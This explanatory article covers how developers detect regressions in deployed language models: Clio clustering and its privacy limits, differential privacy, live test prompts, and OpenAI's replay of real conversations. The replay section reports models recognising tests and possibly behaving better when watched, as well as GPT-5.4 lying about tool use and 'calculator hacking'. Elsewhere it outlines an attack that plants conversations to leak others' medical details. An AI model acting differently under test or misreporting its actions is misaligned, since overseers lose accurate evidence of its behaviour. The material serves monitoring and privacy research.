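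*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of simple one-question tests that an outsider ran on GPT models without producing the habit. LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) did find evidence of it in its own traffic. A few hand-written tests can easily miss a tic that depends on the topic or on a long conversation, but a count of millions of responses can still detect it.

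The count began only because a researcher named the words. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A developer could instead compare the frequency of every word before and after a release. The resulting list would probably include "goblin", but also the names of new films, politicians and software, and someone would have to sort through them. The method would also miss habits without a distinctive vocabulary. A developer needs a more open-ended way of examining conversations to find behaviours that nobody has thought to count.

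## Aggregate summaries of conversations and their privacy protections

Aggregate analysis lets a developer learn what is in its users' conversations without first deciding what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic built the system partly to find "unknown unknowns", meaning problems nobody had thought to test for.

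### How Clio groups conversations

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations and one or more facets, which are questions the system answers about every conversation. Ordinary code can answer some, such as how many messages the conversation contains. A language model answers the others, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. The original version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model.

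Suppose someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model might summarise the conversation as "The user asked for help complaining about a household repair." Another model turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can measure how close two summaries are in meaning.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters. It places *k* centre points among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the sample and keeps the values secret, because people who coordinate abuse could use them to work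 out how much activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, so that the description captures what distinguishes the cluster. A run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into a hierarchy of broader categories. Analysts browse the clusters on a map and can colour them by size, growth or the value of another facet, such as whether Claude refused the request.

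Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. At that price, daily runs of this size would cost about $18,000 a year.

### Four protections and the tests of them

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The summarising model has instructions to leave out private information.
- The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
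- The model that describes clusters has its own instructions to leave out private information.
- An auditing model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

To test these layers, Tamkin and colleagues used a model to score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). The model was right on about 98% of 1,237 test examples. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts scored 1 or 2. After the summarising step, about 1.5% did, and no cluster description scored 3 or below.

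In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, which covered 20 topics and were spread evenly across 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly in a separate set about harmful subjects. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations that covered several subjects, which is a concern for coding agents, whose sessions can run for hours.

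The published results cover only people on Claude's Free and Pro plans. They leave out Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers, so a fault confined to API traffic would not have appeared in them.

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio under different rules. Their runs include some API traffic, skip the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and can link results to individual accounts. A few authorised people can also open example conversations from a cluster. This feature would help an engineer reproduce a fault, but Anthropic reserves it for staff such as the Trust & Safety team. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, which is more accurate for the research runs than for the safety runs.

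### Asking about the failure

Most published Clio results describe what people use Claude for, and these topics are of little use for detecting regressions. For example, if an answer about mortgages contains a stray Thai word, the conversation will still go into a cluster about mortgages.

Topic clusters can still help to locate a fault that shows up in some other measurement. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with another model's ratings of how worrying those conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but comparing them by cluster showed staff that the live classifiers were wrongly flagging advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A developer could similarly compare the share of responses that users regenerate in each topic before and after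 a release.

Finding an unknown kind of fault requires a facet about the assistant's behaviour, such as "Did the assistant's answer go wrong, and if so, how?" Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a facet calls for a problem in every conversation, Claude will always name one, however small. The question therefore needs to explicitly allow the answer "nothing notable", or a classifier has to pick out suspicious conversations first. Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate, partly because Clio's instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harm. They may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

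The 94% accuracy figure offers little reassurance here because it came from facets about topics, and Anthropic warns against citing it for facets that judge how the model behaved. Mistakes are also "hard to catch" because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic's own researchers handle this by rewording their questions over several weeks, which is too slow when a fault is already making answers worse. A developer would do better to write its questions about failures before a release and test them on submitted reports, which staff are allowed to read.

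### The minimum cluster size as a detection floor

Anthropic has not published Clio's minimum cluster size, so this example assumes a minimum of 50 conversations. If a fault affects 0.04% of conversations, a run on 100,000 will contain about 40 cases. Even if Clio describes every case correctly and puts them all in their own cluster, it will withhold that cluster from staff.

If a cluster needs at least *m* conversations to be visible and the sample contains *n*, the lowest prevalence expected to produce a visible cluster is *m*/*n*, or 0.05% in this example. A fault at exactly that prevalence would appear only about half the time, because some random samples contain fewer cases than expected. For a 95% chance of reaching 50 cases, the expected number must be about 63.

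In practice the floor is higher, because the system will not handle every case perfectly. Suppose 100 conversations in a run of 250,000 are affected, and the summaries mention the fault in 60 of them. If k-means splits those 60 evenly between two clusters, each cluster has 30 cases and Clio withholds both. Alternatively, 40 cases might join a cluster of 400 conversations about something similar. They would then supply about five of the 50 summaries that the describing model reads. That model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so it would probably not mention the fault.

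Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster can also hide faults. If an unusual configuration ruins 500 coding sessions for 20 programmers, the cluster meets a minimum of 50 conversations but not a minimum of 50 accounts.

A larger sample of a million conversations would lower the floor to 0.005% and cost about $490 at the prices Tamkin and colleagues used. But a small product may not have that many conversations, and a two-day fault may not produce enough cases at any sample size. Staff can also sample only the traffic where the fault is more common. If the fault that affects 0.04% of all traffic affects 4% of the traffic on one type of server, 100,000 conversations from those servers will contain about 4,000 cases. To do this, staff must already suspect those servers.

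The minimum also distorts changes over time. If cases rise from 45 to 55 between two monthly runs, a cluster appears and the fault looks new, then seems fixed when cases fall back to 45 and the cluster disappears. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Comparing one release with another

Anthropic ran Clio to look for misuse and unexpected harms after launching an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the first version that could operate a computer. Staff used the results to improve safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues report no case in which Clio revealed a production regression.

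According to Anthropic, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows from 300 conversations in May to 450 in June may only have different boundaries. A safer method is to put conversations from both releases into one run and count how many in each cluster came from each release. If the sample holds 50,000 conversations from each release, a cluster of 300 should contain about 150 from each. A split of 100 and 200 would be nearly six standard deviations from even, too far to be chance, though it could still reflect a change in who uses the product.

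Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, results from a sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from a period in April and May 2026 that included a model release. METR compared how long tasks took with different models against Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The preliminary results suggested that newer models save more time. A fall in the time saved could reveal a regression, unless users had started giving the new model harder tasks.

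Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence, and open-ended clusters only to find out what each category contains. A developer could therefore use clusters to discover and name a fault, then use a classifier to count how often it occurs.

### A rise without an identified cause

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Who's in Charge?* to study "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to Claude. In 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe form was distortion of someone's view of reality, in 0.076% of conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations would have contained about 76 such cases, not far above the illustrative minimum of 50.

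In one cluster, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". An engineer could write test prompts from a description like this without seeing any user's conversation.

The researchers also checked whether the behaviour had become more common. Anthropic had already deleted most ordinary conversations from earlier months, so they used conversations that users had rated, which it keeps for longer. They classified more than 500,000 rated conversations dating from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

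The timing suggested that the new models were responsible, but the rise continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a jump at the release. Sharma and colleagues checked whether people had simply begun to discuss riskier subjects. Conversations about those subjects had become more common, but the rate had also risen within them, so the change in subjects could not fully explain the rise. Signs that users were vulnerable had increased too. Perhaps people had become more willing to confide in Claude, or more of the people who rated conversations were vulnerable.

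Better models could have caused the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations show the behaviour and 500 are complaints about plain errors. If a new release halves those complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the same 30 make up 4% instead of 3%. Sharma and colleagues raised this possibility and could not rule it out with their data. They concluded that the rise probably had several causes, and they did not attribute it to any model.

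They also tested one way training might encourage the behaviour. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Its choices did not reduce or increase the behaviour much. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released months after the rise began, so it is weak evidence about the models of May 2025.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so the approval rate would not have signalled a problem. The classifiers detected a change in the rated conversations, but without randomly assigned groups of users, nobody could tell how much of the change came from the model.

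### An attack on Clio's protections

The case for letting more staff see cluster descriptions depends on the descriptions being safe to share. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* with an attacker who adds their own conversations to the data, written to make the system's output reveal details of someone else's conversation. They chose Clio because it was the only system of its kind documented publicly in enough detail to copy.

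The researchers attacked a local copy and used no real patient's data. The targets were 100 synthetic conversations about medical problems, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew each fictional patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease. In the most successful set-up, the attack named a disease for 65% of the targets, and nearly all of those answers were correct.

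That set-up ran Clio on Alibaba's Qwen models. With Claude models, which Anthropic's own version uses, the attack named a disease for only about 17% of targets, though it was always right when it did. When the researchers raised the number of conversations to 100,000, the figure fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The 65% figure therefore overstates the danger to a typical Claude user. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for everyone in the data, and the attack still revealed the diseases of two of their 100 imaginary patients.

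In one experiment across four families of models, 163 cluster descriptions gave away a disease, and the automated auditor removed none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score because they contained no names and described common conditions. Age, gender and a few symptoms can still identify a person to someone who already knows them. The auditor was 98% accurate in Anthropic's own test, but the private details in that test included obvious ones such as names and addresses.

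### The outside researchers and the privacy audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. By their account, the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was considering better filters and tighter access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot that gave three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, access to the tool. Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations, but no conversation text. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description first and altered or removed less than 5% of them. The company then released the descriptions to the public.

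Anthropic gave the cluster summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive phrases had survived in the description. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy violation, but said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. A higher minimum would protect small groups better but hide more faults. In a run on 100,000 conversations, raising it from 50 to 500 would mean that a fault had to appear in 0.5% of conversations to be detected, rather than 0.05%. Anthropic could avoid this in its own searches for regressions by keeping a lower minimum for results that stay inside the company.

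According to the pilot's appendix, planting conversations is possible but impractical. Anthropic announces a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and pass automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues countered that outside researchers know a study's design in advance and could pass it to an acquaintance, and that an attacker can read whatever is publicly released. Anthropic had considered an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher with bad intentions, but not the two working together. Annamalai and colleagues also cited an Anthropic report on misuse to support their claim that malicious actors routinely send huge numbers of conversations.

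The audit is good evidence that an ordinary reader of the released descriptions can't identify anyone. It is weak evidence about planted conversations, because the specialists started with finished clusters and couldn't plant any. An outsider would gain nothing from attacking a search for regressions if the descriptions stayed inside the company. An employee with access to the descriptions might still try such an attack, which is a reason to limit how many employees can read them.

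### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's layers have no mathematical guarantee behind them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that one is difficult to apply to a system that produces rich written descriptions. Differential privacy provides a guarantee by adding randomness to the results. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that are identical except for one person's contribution. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *S*,

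Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. The term *δ* allows for a very small chance that this limit fails. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows. It also holds if the attacker has planted conversations, because those are the same with or without the person's data.

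A common way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The noise has scale Δ/*ε*, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count, and its standard deviation is √2 times that scale. If each person can add at most 1 to a single published count and *ε* = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, which hardly matters.

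Privacy loss grows with the number of results published, because each one reveals a little more about the same people. Suppose a developer publishes the number of users who give a bad rating on each of 30 days, counting each user at most once a day. If the total *ε* for the month is 1, each day gets 1/30. The scale of the noise is then 30, and its standard deviation is about 42.

### What the noise hides

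Noise of that size means little for a whole service and a great deal for a small part of it.

| Traffic | Expected bad ratings a day | Ordinary chance variation (standard deviation) | Variation with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million users, 1% of whom give a bad rating | 10,000 | about 100 | about 108 |
| A small slice | 5 | about 2 | about 42 |

If daily bad ratings in the small slice double from 5 to 10, nobody will see the increase in a single day's figure. Averaging over 15 days on each side of a release helps only a little. The daily number would still have to rise from 5 to nearly 50 for staff to detect the change reliably, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

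The noise also creates false alarms. If each user belongs to only one slice, the developer can publish counts for 200 slices without adding more noise to each. But that makes 6,000 counts over the month, and the noise will typically raise at least one of them by around 250. Staff who searched for the worst slice would find a large increase caused only by noise.

A developer can reduce the noise by publishing fewer numbers. For example, it could replace the 30 daily counts with two totals, one for the 15 days before a release and one for the 15 days after, counting each user once in each. Each total gets half the privacy budget, and the noise has a standard deviation of less than 3. If different people complain each day, a doubling raises the total from 75 to 150, an increase of nearly five times the combined variation from chance and noise. The doubling that was hidden in the daily counts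 is therefore clear under the same budget, but staff have to wait two weeks and must know which date to compare around.

The sparse vector technique is a method for detecting faults that begin on an unknown date. The system privately checks each day's count against a threshold and alerts staff only when a noisy comparison passes it. Days without an alarm use no extra privacy budget, so with *ε* = 1 for the first alarm, the combined noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of about 6 instead of 42. With a sensible threshold, staff could then catch a rise from 5 bad ratings a day to 40, although a rise to 10 would still be too small to detect. However, they lose the chart and learn only the day of the alarm.

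### Private summaries from Google

Researchers at Google built Urania, a system that resembles Clio but has a formal guarantee of differential privacy (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A language model extracts keywords from each conversation, and a differentially private algorithm groups the conversations. The system then counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and writes the group's description from the most common keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, which used Urania to study requests for images, notes that Urania's privacy doesn't depend on a language model removing every private detail.

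Urania publishes a keyword only if its noisy count passes a threshold, because the mere presence of a rare surname in the list would reveal that somebody had typed it. This threshold creates another detection floor. With *ε* = 1, *δ* = 0.00001 and one keyword per person, the threshold is about 12 people under a standard formula. If each person contributes five keywords, it rises to about 63. These figures are close to the illustrative minimum of 50 conversations, so a formal guarantee need not hide many more faults than an informal one, at least in a single run. Repeated runs would have to share the privacy budget, which would raise the threshold.

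Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. Against Clio, every disease the attack named was correct. Against Urania with *ε* = 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the language model, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description. At *ε* = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Both settings are extremely weak, since *e* to the power 25 is about 72 billion, and the researchers say real systems typically don't use such large values. Urania's noise was still a better defence than Clio's auditor. Kairouz co-wrote both Urania and the paper on the Clio attack, so an independent comparison would be useful.

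Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, so someone who has discussed an illness in 20 conversations gets less protection than the stated *ε* suggests. Google has worked separately on what it calls provably private insights, in which a language model labels text inside sealed hardware and only differentially private totals come out. This also addresses the worry about curious employees, because the system's operators cannot look at the text while the model processes it.

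Evidence on the quality of private summaries is mixed. In the image study, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the privacy protection. However, Annamalai and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' own results as showing a substantial loss of quality, including in how many topics the summaries cover. Readers may well prefer a tidy summary of the main topics, but detecting a regression requires covering the small topics too.

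Keyword-based descriptions could expose a sudden increase in the word "goblin", but probably not flattery. Diagnosis also requires knowing which attributes occur together. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer private method, notes that existing methods mostly handle each attribute separately and publish a noisy total for each. OpenAI traced its models' use of "goblin" by finding that two thirds of the mentions came from one personality setting. Separate totals for the word and the setting would not have shown that they occurred together.

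## Test prompts and replayed conversations

Developers can write their own prompts, send them to the live system periodically and freely read the full answers, because no user took part in these conversations. They can also replay users' past conversations by removing identifying details, having a new model write the next reply and grading the results with software. Test prompts can reach any part of the live system, but they cover only what their designers thought to ask. Replay uses real requests, but only from users whose conversations the company keeps and may use for this purpose.

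### Fixed prompts on the live system

In the simplest version, a developer chooses several hundred prompts with checkable answers, sends them to the service every few hours and charts the share answered correctly. Because the prompts and marking stay the same, the score doesn't change when different people use the product, or with the rising standards that Chen and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena.

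Repeating the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 77%. If the developer used different prompts each time, it would need about 2,900 in each round to detect the fall at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. If it reuses the same prompts, only the prompts whose results change affect the comparison. If 5% of prompts go from pass to fail and 2% go from fail to pass, about 600 prompts are enough. Some results will change by chance even when the system has not changed, so developers often run each prompt several times.

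A single score for the whole service can hide a fault that affects only some servers, just as an overall feedback rate can. A service that runs on three kinds of hardware in four regions, with two software versions live during an update, has 24 combinations. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and the developer sends 600 prompts through the same routing as user requests, only about five will reach the faulty servers. If engineers can send all 600 directly to those servers, a serious fault will be obvious. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run evaluations on its production systems, and OpenAI has tested Codex across hardware and software versions.

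### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The scores from such comparisons can be hard to interpret, as an early example showed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests in seven areas, including mathematics, code and medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it.

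A model can score worse because its habits have changed, so GPT-4's lower score does not show that it had lost the ability to test for primes. A model that calls every number composite will score 100% on a test made up only of composite numbers, 50% if half the numbers are prime, and zero if they all are, with the same ability each time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. They also found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions generally, which would lower its scores on many tests.

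Answer format causes similar trouble. Suppose a test runs a model's code exactly as returned, and a new version starts putting formatting marks around the code. Every program will fail, even if the code itself is better than before.

The objection is right about capability, but a production regression is a worsening of behaviour. If a customer's software runs the returned code automatically, the product breaks whether the model has lost the skill or only changed its format. The distinction matters more for the repair, since a line in the system prompt may restore the old format but will not restore a lost skill. A developer can mark each answer twice, once strictly and once after removing the formatting. If only the strict score falls, the format has probably changed and the skill has not.

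Comparing scores from two dates also cannot show when a change happened or how much the score varies in an ordinary week. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed this by repeatedly asking ChatGPT questions from 21 language benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. It tracked how the answers changed but deliberately did not investigate why.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

Pass rates don't measure most of what is in an answer. Two versions of a model can both get 80% of questions right even if one writes in a different tone or leaves out explanations. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same system, without needing an answer key.

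The tester sends the same prompts many times to a reference system and to the live one. To compare two answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the two sets:

distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the live answers − 2 × average match between the two sets.

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long, and two reference answers to the same prompt match at 20 positions on average. Two live answers also match at 20, but a reference answer and a live one match at only 14. The distance, before scaling, is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If the two systems were the same, all three averages would be about 20 and the distance would be close to zero. The tester can estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce by pooling the answers, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two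 sets and recalculating the distance.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open models that they had altered themselves. Some alterations stored the model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Each test used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected ten continuations of each fragment from each system, or 250 per system. In the median case, the test detected the alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting weights stored in 16-bit form, which is close to full precision.

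The test could also detect extra training. The researchers trained a model further on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia fragments. After 42 small training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. A developer might therefore detect a change to a model's weights with prompts unrelated to it, which helps when nobody knows which behaviours have changed.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. One differed about as much as another company's model would have. Coding and general instruction prompts exposed more differences than the Wikipedia fragments did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test; the researchers disclose this and say that no provider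 learned of the results before publication.

### When a difference is a regression

A statistically detectable difference may be an improvement. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found that the distance was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy, explaining about 39% of its variation. Every deliberate model update would also trigger the statistical test, whether or not it made the answers worse.

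The test is most useful when the answers should be the same, such as when a company runs identical weights on two kinds of chip or compares two days with no release between them. Any detectable difference then needs an explanation. Serving faults often cause such differences. Engineers can read the differing answers because the prompts are their own.

The test is much less sensitive to rare faults. If a fault affects a share *f* of requests, the live answers are a mixture of normal and faulty ones, and the distance is only *f*² times what it would be if every answer were faulty. The number of answers needed therefore rises roughly in proportion to 1/*f*². If detecting a fault takes 250 answers when it affects every request, it takes about 25,000 when the fault affects one request in ten, and nearly 4 million when it affects 0.8%. This is another strong reason to test each group of servers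 separately.

A pass also covers only the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinguishable from the official model's. According to the paper, passing would not have certified a reseller as faithful, because the test compares only the answers it samples.

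### Tracking token probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to detect a small change. If the probability that a model starts its answer with "Yes" rises from 50% to 51%, a developer who only counts answers needs about 39,000 answers from each version to detect the change. A developer can always record the logarithm of each likely token's probability for its own model instead, and some APIs also report these values.

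The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore average them over repeated requests, each for only one token of output, and test whether the averages have changed. Their method can detect a single step of further training, and they say it costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. At that price, a company could check every server group many times a day.

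*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies monitoring by an outsider who can see only the system's answers. It uses only the first token of each reply, because each later token depends on the ones before it, which complicates the statistics. It divides monitoring into a first stage that records the system's normal behaviour and a second that checks for changes, and it focuses on reducing the cost of the second stage because that stage runs repeatedly.

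These methods are sensitive because they use only a small part of the model's output. The change from one training step may be far too small for any user to notice, so staff would have to decide how large a shift deserves attention. A first-token test can also miss a fault that begins halfway through a long answer. If the serving software reports probabilities before it chooses a token, a bug in the code that chooses tokens could give users nonsense without changing the reported probabilities. A sensible developer would run a probability test often, since it takes little compute, and a test of full answers less often.

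### Thirty-five versions of one coding agent

Tests that call the model directly leave out the harness, which can change much faster than the model does. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source coding agents, which each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Users often reported that an agent had got worse after an update, and they usually blamed the model.

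The researchers isolated the effect of the harness by running 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in which automated tests check the repair. The share of bugs fixed did not improve by a statistically significant amount across the releases, and some early versions did better than later ones. However, later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

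With only fifty tasks and success rates near 50%, a comparison of two releases that treats their results as independent will reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Using the same tasks throughout and looking for a trend across all 35 releases makes smaller changes detectable, but the study could still have missed a modest change between neighbouring versions. The increase in tokens is easier to detect because every task yields a count, whether or not the agent fixes the bug. Users who pay by the token or have a usage limit would reasonably regard the doubling in token use as a regression, even if the success rate stayed the same.

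The study also found that drops in quality most often accompanied edits to the code that communicates with the model and to context management, which decides what the model sees of the earlier session. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning, was also a fault in context management. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs (the correlation between the share of features and the success rate was 0.438) but cost more to run. These are associations across 35 releases of one product, so they suggest where to test first but do not establish causes.

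The project's automated checks missed every specific drop in quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented. The checks tested whether the harness code ran correctly, but not whether the agent still worked well. The researchers suggest this is probably because full benchmarks are expensive to run on every release. A developer could reduce the cost by running a few dozen tasks on each release and a larger set whenever someone edits context management.

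### What fixed prompts miss

A test set covers only the situations its designers included. The Claude Code bug appeared in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an agent working through 50 tasks without a break would never have triggered it. Long sessions are expensive to test and hard to mark, but short prompts may never reach servers that handle only long ones.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decide whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from several conventional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style wording and requests for a file with a telltale name seemed to reveal the tests. This matters when checking for flattery or deception, because a model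 may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. It hardly matters for a serving fault that garbles text.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used real conversations to avoid both problems. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
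2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for the automated graders, and estimate how common each behaviour will be.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The ChatGPT part of the study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, API customers and the coding agent Codex. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the researchers used the text, and the researchers published only totals and comparisons.

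Replaying conversations can separate a change in the model from a change in its users. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of the 2025 rise in disempowering conversations came from newer models. If they had run the same conversations through the models from before and after the rise, the users and topics would have been identical, so any difference in the replies would have come from the models. A company can only do this if it keeps its old models and enough conversations that it is allowed to use.

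### How the forecasts compared with later traffic

Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with traffic from 7 to 21 days after its release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The figures here come from the later forecasts and are given as incidents per 100,000 replies.

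| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate had tripled. A developer with that forecast could have delayed the release or tried to fix the problem first. But for the last three behaviours, replay predicted a fall from the earlier live rates, and all three rose. The true rate of "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been much closer.

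*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Behaviours that change this much are the ones that matter for detecting a regression, but a developer cannot know in advance which they will be.

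The researchers also tested whether replay could predict the direction of change. Over three releases there were 13 large changes in disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test set, made up of prompts that earlier models had answered badly, predicted it correctly for 7.

To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The results should have matched its live behaviour, but for some categories they were far off. The researchers suspect that their replay software generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Until the copy is that good, comparing replays of the old and new models is safer, because an error that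 affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI's figures on the direction of change come from such comparisons.

Live rates also varied a good deal while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A difference between one week's count before a release and one week's count after it is therefore weak evidence of a regression.

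Replay can also reveal behaviours that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. But the researchers ran that search in hindsight, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others the search would catch.

### Replay before the release of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives safety estimates from replaying GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5. Some forms of misbehaviour became more common and others less common. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspected that its privacy filter was producing false positives and affecting the two models differently. The card does not explain how, but removing personal details could distort the measurement. For example, if the filter removed a name from the user's message, a correct mention of that name in the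 reply could look invented.

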